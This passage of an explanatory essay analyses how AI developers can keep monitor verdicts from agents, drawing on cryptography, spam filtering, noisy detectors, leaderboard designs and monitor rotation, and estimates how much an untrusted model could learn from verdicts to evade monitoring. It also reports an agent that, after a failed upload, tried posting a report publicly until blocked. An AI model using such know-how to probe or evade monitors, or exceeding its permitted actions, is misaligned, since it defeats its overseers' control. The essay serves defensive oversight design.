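This is easy to describe, but many companies got it wrong. Böck, Somorovsky and Young (2018) reported in *Return Of Bleichenbacher's Oracle Threat (ROBOT)* that almost a third of the 100 most popular websites, including Facebook and PayPal, were vulnerable. They found the problem in 2017, nineteen years after the original paper. Some servers always sent the right error message but sent it twice when the secret was invalid. Others closed the connection or left it open until it timed out.

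An attacker needed fewer queries when each answer revealed more. Böck and colleagues cite averages from about 10,000 to 18 million queries for an improved version of the attack.

A server that sends identical replies may still take slightly longer over some of them, as Bleichenbacher warned in 1998. *Everlasting ROBOT* (Kario, 2023) reports successful attacks on several programs using only the time they took to decrypt. The programs' developers had known for 25 years what they were supposed to hide, and they had to hide it in only one small operation.

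### A rejection that looks like an acceptance

A newer standard, NIST's *Module-Lattice-Based Key-Encapsulation Mechanism Standard* (FIPS 203, 2024), builds the concealment into the method itself. It describes ML-KEM, a way for two computers to agree on a secret key that experts believe even a quantum computer couldn't work out.

1. The sender picks a random value, derives a key from it and encrypts the value. The value also determines every choice made in the encryption.
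2. The receiver decrypts the message, encrypts the result again in the same way and compares this with the message that arrived.
3. If the two match, the receiver derives the same key as the sender.
4. If they don't, the receiver computes a different key from the message and a secret random value of its own. NIST calls this "implicit rejection".

Either way, the receiver gets a 256-bit key. Someone who doesn't know the receiver's secret value can't tell a replacement key from a real one. The same invalid message always produces the same replacement. If the receiver drew a new random key each time, a sender who could compare the results would see that they differed and know that the message had failed.

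The standard treats the verdict as a secret. The program must destroy it before finishing and may not return it in any form. The standard also prohibits using the underlying encryption without this protection.

ML-KEM does reject some messages openly. A message of the wrong length fails a check before the receiver decrypts anything. The sender learns nothing from this rejection, because it could have counted the bytes itself. A monitor can likewise openly refuse actions that break published rules. If an agent has already been told that it may never delete anything on the shared server, it can predict with certainty that a deletion will be refused, so the refusal gives it zero bits of information.

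Concealment has practically no downside for honest users of ML-KEM. With the settings that NIST recommends as a default, two computers that follow the procedure and receive each other's messages intact will end up with different keys about once in 4 × 10⁴⁹ attempts, so users will almost certainly never have to find out why a genuine message silently failed.

Most monitors can't copy this exactly. A random string can stand in for a key because a real key also looks random, but an agent can check whether a library was deleted by listing the files on the server. To fake the deletion, the developer would also have to fake the listing and keep it consistent with everything the agent reads for the rest of the session.

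A monitor comes closest to acting without revealing its verdict when an agent requests a password it has no business having. The monitor could supply a random string instead, and the agent couldn't tell until it tried to log in. The failed login would alert the agent, but it would also show the developer that the agent had tried to use the password as well as asking for it.

Monitors also make far more mistakes than ML-KEM. If the Codex monitor had faked success instead of denying actions, and had wrongly flagged even a few harmless ones, the agent would have built the rest of its work on files that didn't exist or changes that never happened. Its user might not have discovered this for weeks.

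The last difference is that ML-KEM can destroy its verdict, because nobody needs it afterwards, while a developer has to keep the monitor's flags and act on them, which the agent may notice.

### Signals that nobody meant to send

The most obvious way a monitor can reveal its suspicions is through delay. Suppose it approves most actions in one second but takes a minute over the 1% that look suspicious. An agent with access to a clock can tell which of its actions looked suspicious, even if the monitor eventually approves them all. Making every action wait a full minute would remove this signal, but total waiting time for the 720 reviewed actions in the Codex snapshot would rise from 19 minutes to 12 hours.

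A monitor that works after the fact, as OpenAI's does, avoids this problem because the agent never waits for it. OpenAI would still like to reduce the delay. In an article about an earlier version of the system, the technology news site IT Brief Australia said that shorter delays could eventually allow checks before an action runs. Such checks would stop more harm, but they would also let agents see the monitor's verdicts immediately, whereas agents now seldom notice its flags.

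An action that visibly has no effect is almost as clear a sign of failure as an error message, and the agent may respond to it the same way. In an example from Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed without a monitor being involved. Claude then tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site, and the classifier blocked it. If a monitor makes actions fail without explanation, an agent that is only trying to finish its task may try something worse.

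People also reveal verdicts. If a reviewer asks the agent why it deleted the library, the agent learns which action was flagged. Moving the agent to a different task reveals less, but an agent that knows how its work normally goes might still infer the reason. Users are probably the hardest to control. When OpenAI's session monitor alerts a user, the user can mention the alert in the same conversation.

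Acting on a silent flag can therefore reveal it, so how much the agents learn depends more on the number of visible reactions than on the number of flags. In the earlier example of a team of 10,000 agents, the 72,000 verdicts would carry about 5,700 bits if the agents saw them all. If the developer kept the 700 rejections silent and visibly reacted to only seven of them, the agents would get about 100 bits. Cutting visible reactions to a hundredth reduces the information only to about a fifty-fifth, because rarer reactions each carry more information.

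The flags may be few enough to handle this way. IT Brief Australia reported about 1,000 moderately serious alerts over the five months, many of them from OpenAI's deliberate tests. With at least ten million sessions, that is at most about one alert per 10,000 sessions. Staff could read every alert and visibly intervene in only a handful of sessions. But even if a flag stays hidden throughout a session, the developer could reveal it to a later version of the model by using it in training.

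### Junk folders and shadow bans

E-mail providers have used something like a silent flag for decades. They usually send a message that looks like spam to the recipient's junk folder without telling the sender. The recipient can retrieve a genuine message from the folder, which corrects the filter's mistake without revealing anything to spammers. An AI monitor could similarly show its flags to the user or a reviewer and keep them out of the agent's context.

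The arrangement works less well than it appears to. A sender who also has an account with the provider can e-mail that account and check whether the message went to the junk folder. Ordinary senders whose mail is misfiled may not find out. A job applicant, for example, may just assume that the employer wasn't interested.

Social networks do something similar when they leave a post up but show it to fewer people. Leerssen's *An end to shadow banning?* defines shadow banning as moderation that is undetectable to those affected. People notice when a platform removes their post or suspends their account, but they are much less likely to notice that it has moved the post down other users' feeds or left it out of search results. A low view count is a hint, but views vary so much that a single post with few views is weak evidence.

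European law now restricts this kind of secrecy. Article 17 of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) requires platforms to give users a statement of reasons when they restrict what those users have posted. Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment* reproduces the article, which covers demotion and reduced visibility as well as removal. The statement has to specify the kind of restriction, and platforms must provide it by the date the restriction takes effect.

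The duty to give reasons doesn't apply to "deceptive high-volume commercial content", which in practice means spam. This exception fits the concern about learning from verdicts, since a spammer who got a reason for every rejected message would have excellent training data. It is weaker evidence that withholding reasons works, because legislators may also have thought it pointless to send explanations to millions of fake accounts.

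The exception also requires the platform to know who the spammers are. If it wrongly classifies a small shop as a spammer, the shop gets no explanation and may never learn that there is a decision to contest. A developer with an untrusted model has a harder version of this problem, because spam can often be recognised by its volume, but a harmless agent and one that is studying the monitor may submit similar actions for a long time.

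Article 17 protects people who use online platforms. It doesn't seem to give an AI agent any right to know why its developer's monitor rejected a command. The people who rely on the agent's work have a stronger claim to an explanation, and a developer can usually give them one without showing it to the agent.

### What secrecy costs

An agent can't correct mistakes it is never told about. Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI agents, sends the agent an explanation each time an action is blocked. The agent then usually continues in a safer or narrower way, and users are interrupted at least once in only about 7% of chats in this mode. If the Codex agent's seven denials had been silent flags instead, it would have had no reason to change course.

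Agents that are mostly harmless get these benefits every day. Secrecy helps only if an untrusted model tries to learn from the verdicts, which may never happen. It therefore makes sense for a developer to hide verdicts mainly where an honest agent has little use for them.

A monitor can explain a rejection by advising the agent what to do next, without describing its own reasoning. An honest agent can follow advice such as "Ask the user before deleting shared files." Giving the reason instead, as in "The command looked suspicious because of this phrase," would help that agent no more, and an untrusted model could learn from it what the monitor was looking at. The advice still reveals that the monitor rejected the action, but it omits the information most useful for evasion.

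Secrecy also hides the monitor's mistakes from the people running it. When a monitor blocks harmless work, users complain, and the developer learns that something is wrong. Silent flags produce no complaints, so a developer who relies on them has to check a sample for false alarms.

A monitor has the least choice about revealing its verdict when an action is irreversible. If the deleted library exists in a backup, the developer can let the deletion go ahead, flag it silently and restore the files that evening. If there is no backup, or the action would publish private data, the monitor has to block it, and the agent will see that it did. Later review is still necessary because a monitor can miss attacks. In tests with synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, Anthropic's classifier still missed 7% after the company had strengthened it.

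A developer could therefore block irreversible actions openly and keep the monitor's other verdicts secret. But this would reveal the most about how the monitor judges irreversible actions, where a miss would do the most damage. Fixed, published rules suit these actions better than case-by-case judgment. If the rules forbid an agent from ever deleting files that have no backup, it learns nothing from being refused, and the developer can reserve the monitor's judgment for actions that someone can still undo.

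## Do noise, coarse answers and changing monitors slow learning?

An agent will notice when a monitor blocks its action, but a developer can still make the monitor's verdicts less useful for learning. The developer could make some verdicts wrong on purpose, give feedback less often, or change the monitor before the agent has learned much about it.

### Verdicts flipped at random

Suppose a developer reverses a share *e* of all verdicts at random. Each label-only verdict can then carry at most

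1 − H(e)

bits about the monitor's real judgment, where H is the same entropy formula as before. Flipping 10% of verdicts leaves 0.53 bits, and flipping 25% leaves 0.19. A learner who was getting a full bit from each verdict would therefore need about 1.9 times as many verdicts in the first case and 5.3 times as many in the second.

Gu and Xu (2023), in *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting*, give a more exact count for one kind of search, which finds an item's place in a sorted list by asking yes-or-no questions. With a million items and no wrong answers, 20 questions are enough. If the searcher accepts a 1% chance of error, their formula gives about 42 questions when 10% of answers are wrong and about 121 when 25% are. (The formula is exact only in the limit of very long lists.)

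That delay is modest, and the noise needed to produce it makes the monitor much less accurate. If a monitor misses 5% of forbidden actions, flipping 10% of its verdicts raises the miss rate to 14%, and flipping 25% raises it to 27.5%, so more of the model's blind attempts would succeed. Noise also blocks harmless work. In the Codex snapshot, flipping 10% of verdicts would have turned about 71 of the 713 approvals into denials.

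A developer could flip some of the monitor's acceptances to rejections but leave every rejection unchanged. The monitor would then reject some acceptable actions, and its miss rate would not rise. But with 10% of acceptances flipped, a verdict can still carry 0.76 bits of information.

Noise hides more of what a model could learn from ordinary work. If the monitor would reject 1% of actions without noise, flipping 10% of its verdicts reduces the average information per verdict from 0.08 bits to 0.025, because only about one in twelve rejections is then real.

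All these figures assume that the learner can't do better by submitting the same action again. If the monitor decides afresh each time whether to flip a verdict, a learner can resubmit an action and see which verdict is more common. Gu and Xu's formula gives an average of fewer than four repeats to be 99% sure of the real verdict at 10% noise, and ten at 25%. *The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search* (2009) analyses the same method for searches among any set of hypotheses.

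The developer can prevent this by having the monitor give the same answer whenever the same action comes up. Gu and Xu cite work on sorting when comparisons can't be repeated. Getting the whole order right is then impossible, but if fewer than one answer in sixteen is wrong, a known method puts every item close to its proper place. Fixed noise therefore limits how precisely a learner can work out what the monitor accepts, though an approximate idea may be all it needs. Also, if fixed noise makes the monitor accept a forbidden action, that action will get through every time.

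### Noise inside the detector and misleading scores

Most research on noisy detectors adds noise before the verdict instead of flipping the verdict afterwards. In *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021) add a little random noise to every picture before it reaches an image classifier. Obvious cases usually keep their labels, though close ones may change, so the noise causes fewer errors than randomly flipping labels would. They found the protection depends on how large the noise is compared with the changes an attacker is testing. More noise protects better but lowers accuracy more on ordinary pictures.

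In *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks*, Nguyen, Lao and colleagues (2023) add the noise to the classifier's intermediate calculations instead. They report that this helps against attackers who see only labels as well as those who see scores, with little loss of accuracy. But in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026) argue that an attacker can average out random noise by making more queries.

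*Dashed Line Defense* (Fu, Guo and Luo, 2026) compared several defences against attackers who could see scores, using 1,000 pictures and allowing 2,500 queries for each. Without a defence, one standard classifier labelled only 1.6% of the pictures correctly after the attack. Adding noise to the input raised this to 46.4% or 53.3%, depending on the amount of noise, but lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures by 2.6 or 4.2 percentage points.

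Their own defence, published in February 2026, changes the classifier's scores but not its label. An attempt that comes closer to fooling the classifier sometimes gets a better score and sometimes a worse one, so the attacker can't tell which changes help. Accuracy rose to 72.3% under the standard attack and was 60.9% under the most damaging of four versions of the attack.

The second figure is more informative, as an older defence of the same type shows. Its accuracy was 73.4% under the standard attack, slightly better than the new defence's, but fell to 22.2% under an attack adapted to it. The new defence may also be weaker than it looks, because its own designers tested it, and the four versions they tried were all variations on one attack.

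In October 2026, Javeri and colleagues proposed another way to deliberately distort scores. Their method uses the classifier's internal calculations to find the misleading signal that would slow an attacker most. It keeps the top label the same and limits how far the probabilities move.

Neither design does much to protect a monitor that gives only verdicts. Fu and colleagues say that against attackers who see only labels, their design "neither helps nor harms". Distorting scores is useful when a company has to show them to customers, but a developer who can keep the scores from the agent has less reason to distort them.

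### Two ways to ration feedback

People who run machine learning competitions have a similar problem. On Kaggle, a competition site, contestants submit predictions for test cases whose answers are secret. A public leaderboard shows their scores on some of the cases, and their scores on the rest decide the winner. Contestants can submit many times, so they may gradually fit their predictions to the public cases. Their public scores then rise without any real improvement, which is called *overfitting*.

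Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, proposed a leaderboard that gives away much less. It works as follows:

1. A contestant submits predictions, and the leaderboard scores them privately.
2. If the score beats the contestant's previous best by a set margin, the leaderboard publishes the new score, rounded to the nearest multiple of that margin.
3. Otherwise it shows the previous best again.

With *k* submissions and *n* test cases, the gap between the published best score and the true one is at most on the order of

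(log k / n)^(1/3)

On an ordinary leaderboard, the gap can grow as √k, where k is the number of submissions. Going from a thousand submissions to a million could therefore make the gap about 32 times as large, but would raise the Ladder's limit by only 26%. Blum and Hardt also prove that no leaderboard can reduce the gap below the order of √(log k / n).

The proof counts possible histories, much like the argument behind the Głuch and Urbanke floor. Scores run from 0 to 1, so with a margin of 0.01 the best score can improve only about a hundred times, and all other submissions get an answer the contestant has already seen. A thousand submissions reveal at most about 1,900 bits. Kaggle gave scores to five decimal places at the time, which allowed up to 16,600 bits for the same number of submissions.

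In a simulation with 4,000 test cases, an adversarial contestant got a far better score than it deserved under Kaggle's ordinary scoring, though its predictions were no better than guessing. Under the Ladder, its score stayed within the range expected from luck. The two methods ranked 1,785 real submissions from a photo competition almost identically, so using the Ladder would have done honest contestants little harm.

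Later work found two weaknesses in the Ladder. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports that a contestant can severely overfit it when there are few test cases. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that if one contestant holds *M* accounts, the number of test cases needed for the same accuracy grows in proportion to *M*. By that rule, a team of 10,000 agents, each with a separate Ladder, would need 10,000 times as many cases. Blum and Hardt's alternative keeps one Ladder for each place in the ranking instead of one for each contestant, so extra accounts don't help.

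The other design, the *reusable holdout*, comes from *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015). An analyst can study one set of data freely but can consult a second set, the holdout, only through a program. The analyst asks for an average, such as a model's accuracy, and the program calculates it on both sets. If the two results roughly agree, the program returns the first set's result, and the analyst learns only that the holdout agrees. Otherwise, it returns the holdout's result with random noise added and takes one unit from a fixed budget. It stops answering when the budget runs out.

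The number of questions a reusable holdout can answer grows exponentially with its size, provided that the number of questions that reveal overfitting grows more slowly than the square of its size. Dwork and colleagues tested the method on 10,000 cases with random labels, where true accuracy cannot exceed 50%. When they reused an ordinary holdout, the reported accuracy was over 63%. The reusable holdout prevented this error, even with weaker settings than the proof requires.

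### Little overfitting among ordinary contestants

In practice, few contestants seem to need such protection. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) compared public and final scores in 120 Kaggle competitions, some with as many as 35,000 submissions. Even among the best entries, overfitting usually made a difference of less than one percentage point.

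The exceptions mostly had very few test cases, in one instance only 90, or a flawed split between public and private cases. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 cases as a reasonable minimum. *Kaggle Chronicles*, a 2025 review, shows competitions in which the two scores diverged and concludes that contestants can easily overfit a public leaderboard. But the review selected the competitions with the largest gaps, so it doesn't contradict the earlier finding about typical ones.

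Some AI benchmarks still use small test sets. According to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026), ARC Prize had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks by 2024, and its organisers acknowledged the risk of overfitting.

Kaggle's contestants also had little to gain from overfitting, because their scores on the private cases determined who won. The 2019 result is therefore good evidence that ordinary trial and error leaks less information than the worst-case theory allows, but we can infer little from it about an untrusted model that is trying to learn where a monitor fails.

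### Why an average is different from a verdict

The guarantees for the Ladder and the reusable holdout apply to averages over many test cases, whereas a monitor's verdict concerns one action. With *n* = 1, the Ladder's error bound exceeds the whole range of scores after three submissions, so it guarantees nothing.

The two kinds of error also have different causes. A contestant who overfits has exploited chance features of the test set, and the advantage disappears on new cases. An untrusted model would be looking for real weaknesses in the monitor, which remain on new cases. Adding test cases therefore fixes overfitting but not the monitor's weaknesses.

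A monitor also can't wait for a clear improvement before it answers, because the agent can't go on with the repair until it is told whether its download was allowed.

One result from Dwork and colleagues does apply to single yes-or-no answers. Their SparseValidate method allows *m* questions but stops after *B* failures. If any question chosen in advance has at most a probability β of producing a failure, a question chosen using earlier answers has a probability of at most about m^B × β. The same kind of count limits what a model can learn when a developer ends its run after a few rejections, and the guarantee weakens just as fast.

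Rationed feedback is more useful to the developers themselves. When they compare versions of a model by how often a second, held-back monitor flags each one, they are comparing averages over many cases. With a Ladder, they would learn only when a version was clearly better, which would preserve more of the second monitor's value as an independent check.

### Several monitors

If a developer has five different monitors and picks one at random for each action, a learner has to evade nearly all of them to get through reliably. Suppose it finds a kind of forbidden action that four of the monitors always accept and the fifth always rejects. The action gets through 80% of the time, which is below a 95% standard for reliable evasion. But random choice doesn't reduce the chance of a single lucky success, because the overall miss rate is the average of the five monitors' miss rates.

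Requiring all five monitors to accept each action is much safer, since the same forbidden action would never get through. But it takes five times as many reviews and produces more false alarms. If each monitor wrongly rejects 1% of harmless actions, independently of the others, at least one of the five will reject 4.9% of them.

A second monitor helps most if it catches what the first one misses. *Phantomware* (2026) describes EXE-scanner, a malware detector trained only on programs altered to evade detection. Running it after an existing detector raised the share of malware caught from 91% to over 97%, which cut misses by about two-thirds. The first detector didn't need retraining, which could have made it worse at something else.

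Two monitors that each miss 5% of attacks would together miss only 0.25% if their mistakes were independent. Two copies of the same language model would probably share many mistakes, so adding the second would reduce misses much less.

### Does an evasion survive a change of monitor?

Regularly replacing a monitor should make a learner's knowledge of it outdated. How well this works depends on how much the new monitor has in common with the old one.

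The easiest way to replace a detector is to retrain it from a different random start. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) tested this on a detector in commercial use. Altered malware that fooled the original 90% of the time fooled a retrained copy only 35% of the time. That is still a high blind success rate, and the Głuch and Urbanke formula gives a lower bound of only two queries for it. When attackers had more retrained copies to practise on, their success rate rose towards that of a direct attack.

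A bigger change in the monitor's design doesn't necessarily help more. When McFadden and colleagues switched from one type of Android malware detector to another, 44.7% of the altered programs that had evaded the first also evaded the second. Their trained attack program, which could make new alterations and receive the second detector's verdicts, succeeded 87.4% of the time within twenty queries and overtook the reused alterations after about two. Replacing a monitor therefore seems to reduce the effectiveness of existing evasions more than the general ability to produce new ones.

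*Mal-D2GAN* (2025) retrained several malware detectors on altered malware, and they then caught all the old examples. It next retrained the program that produced the malware, and three of the detectors caught less than 1% of the new output. The experiment assumes that attackers can obtain the updated detector, as they can when a company sells it. If the monitor were private, the learner would have to start collecting verdicts again.

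How often a developer needs to replace a monitor depends on how fast those verdicts come in. At the rate in the Codex snapshot, an agent that took 5,000 actions a day would see 360 verdicts before a daily replacement. A team of 10,000 such agents would see 3.6 million, so daily replacement would do little to slow their learning if they could share what they learned. The new monitor also has to differ substantially from the old one, since routine updates to antivirus products changed their verdicts very little in seven months.

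### A security product that changed by itself

Some commercial products now change their behaviour without anyone replacing them. Microsoft Defender XDR, for example, combines rules that customers set with an automatic system that Microsoft runs. Prinos and Brush (2026), in *Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap*, wanted to compare two AI agents that chose the customer's rules, so they ran simulated attacks on a network of eight computers protected by Defender.

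On 18 May 2026, before either agent had set any rules, the automatic system recorded 111 blocks during a test attack. Two days later, on the same network with the same settings, it recorded 991, and new kinds of block appeared. Some of the variation probably came from the product's memory of earlier attacks, because the counts were much lower once the researchers began clearing old alerts between runs. Some drift remained even then.

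This would presumably make the product harder to learn about from outside, although Prinos and Brush didn't test that. It did make the product harder to evaluate. In seven of the eight trials, the rules the agents chose accounted for at most about a quarter of the blocks, and often for less than 2%. Anyone who judged the agents by the total number of blocks would mostly have been measuring changes in Microsoft's system.

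The records were incomplete as well. Microsoft's logs recorded some repeated blocks only once an hour, and two of the fifteen interventions that the attacking software noticed were missing from the records the researchers checked. An AI developer whose monitor behaved like this could struggle to tell whether rejections fell because the agent was behaving better, because the monitor had changed, or because the agent had learned to evade it.

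### What each measure costs

| Measure | Accuracy | Auditability | Upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flipping 10% of verdicts | A 5% miss rate becomes 14%, and one harmless action in ten gets rejected | Nobody can tell a deliberate flip from a mistake without a record of the flips | Low |
| Noise inside the detector | A loss of 2.6 to 4.2 points in one test on images | The same action may get a different verdict when someone checks it later | Low |
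| Altered scores | No change to verdicts, but less accurate scores | Staff need separate access to the real scores | Low until someone adapts to the distortion |
| The Ladder or a reusable holdout | Small improvements may go unreported | Developers see fewer of the results | New test cases when the old ones wear out |
| Random choice among monitors | The average of all the monitors | The log must show which monitor judged each action | Several monitors to maintain |
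| Regular replacement | Depends on each new monitor | Test results for the old monitor don't cover the new one | A new monitor and new tests each time |

Good records make measures that use random numbers much easier to audit. If the developer saves the random numbers and the version of the monitor with each verdict, an investigator can reproduce the decision exactly. The developer has to keep these records out of the agent's reach, because the agent could use them to remove the noise. Saving this information is harder when another company runs the monitor and can change it without notice.

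The main drawback of replacing monitors is the repeated testing. To be confident that a new monitor catches at least 95% of some kind of forbidden action, a developer needs to see it catch 59 fresh examples in a row, the same number needed to prove that an evasion is reliable. Weekly replacement would use up more than 3,000 examples a year for each kind of action, even if every monitor passed the first time. Reusing the same 59 would require fewer examples, but the developer would then be choosing monitors that do well on those particular cases, just as a contestant can overfit a leaderboard.
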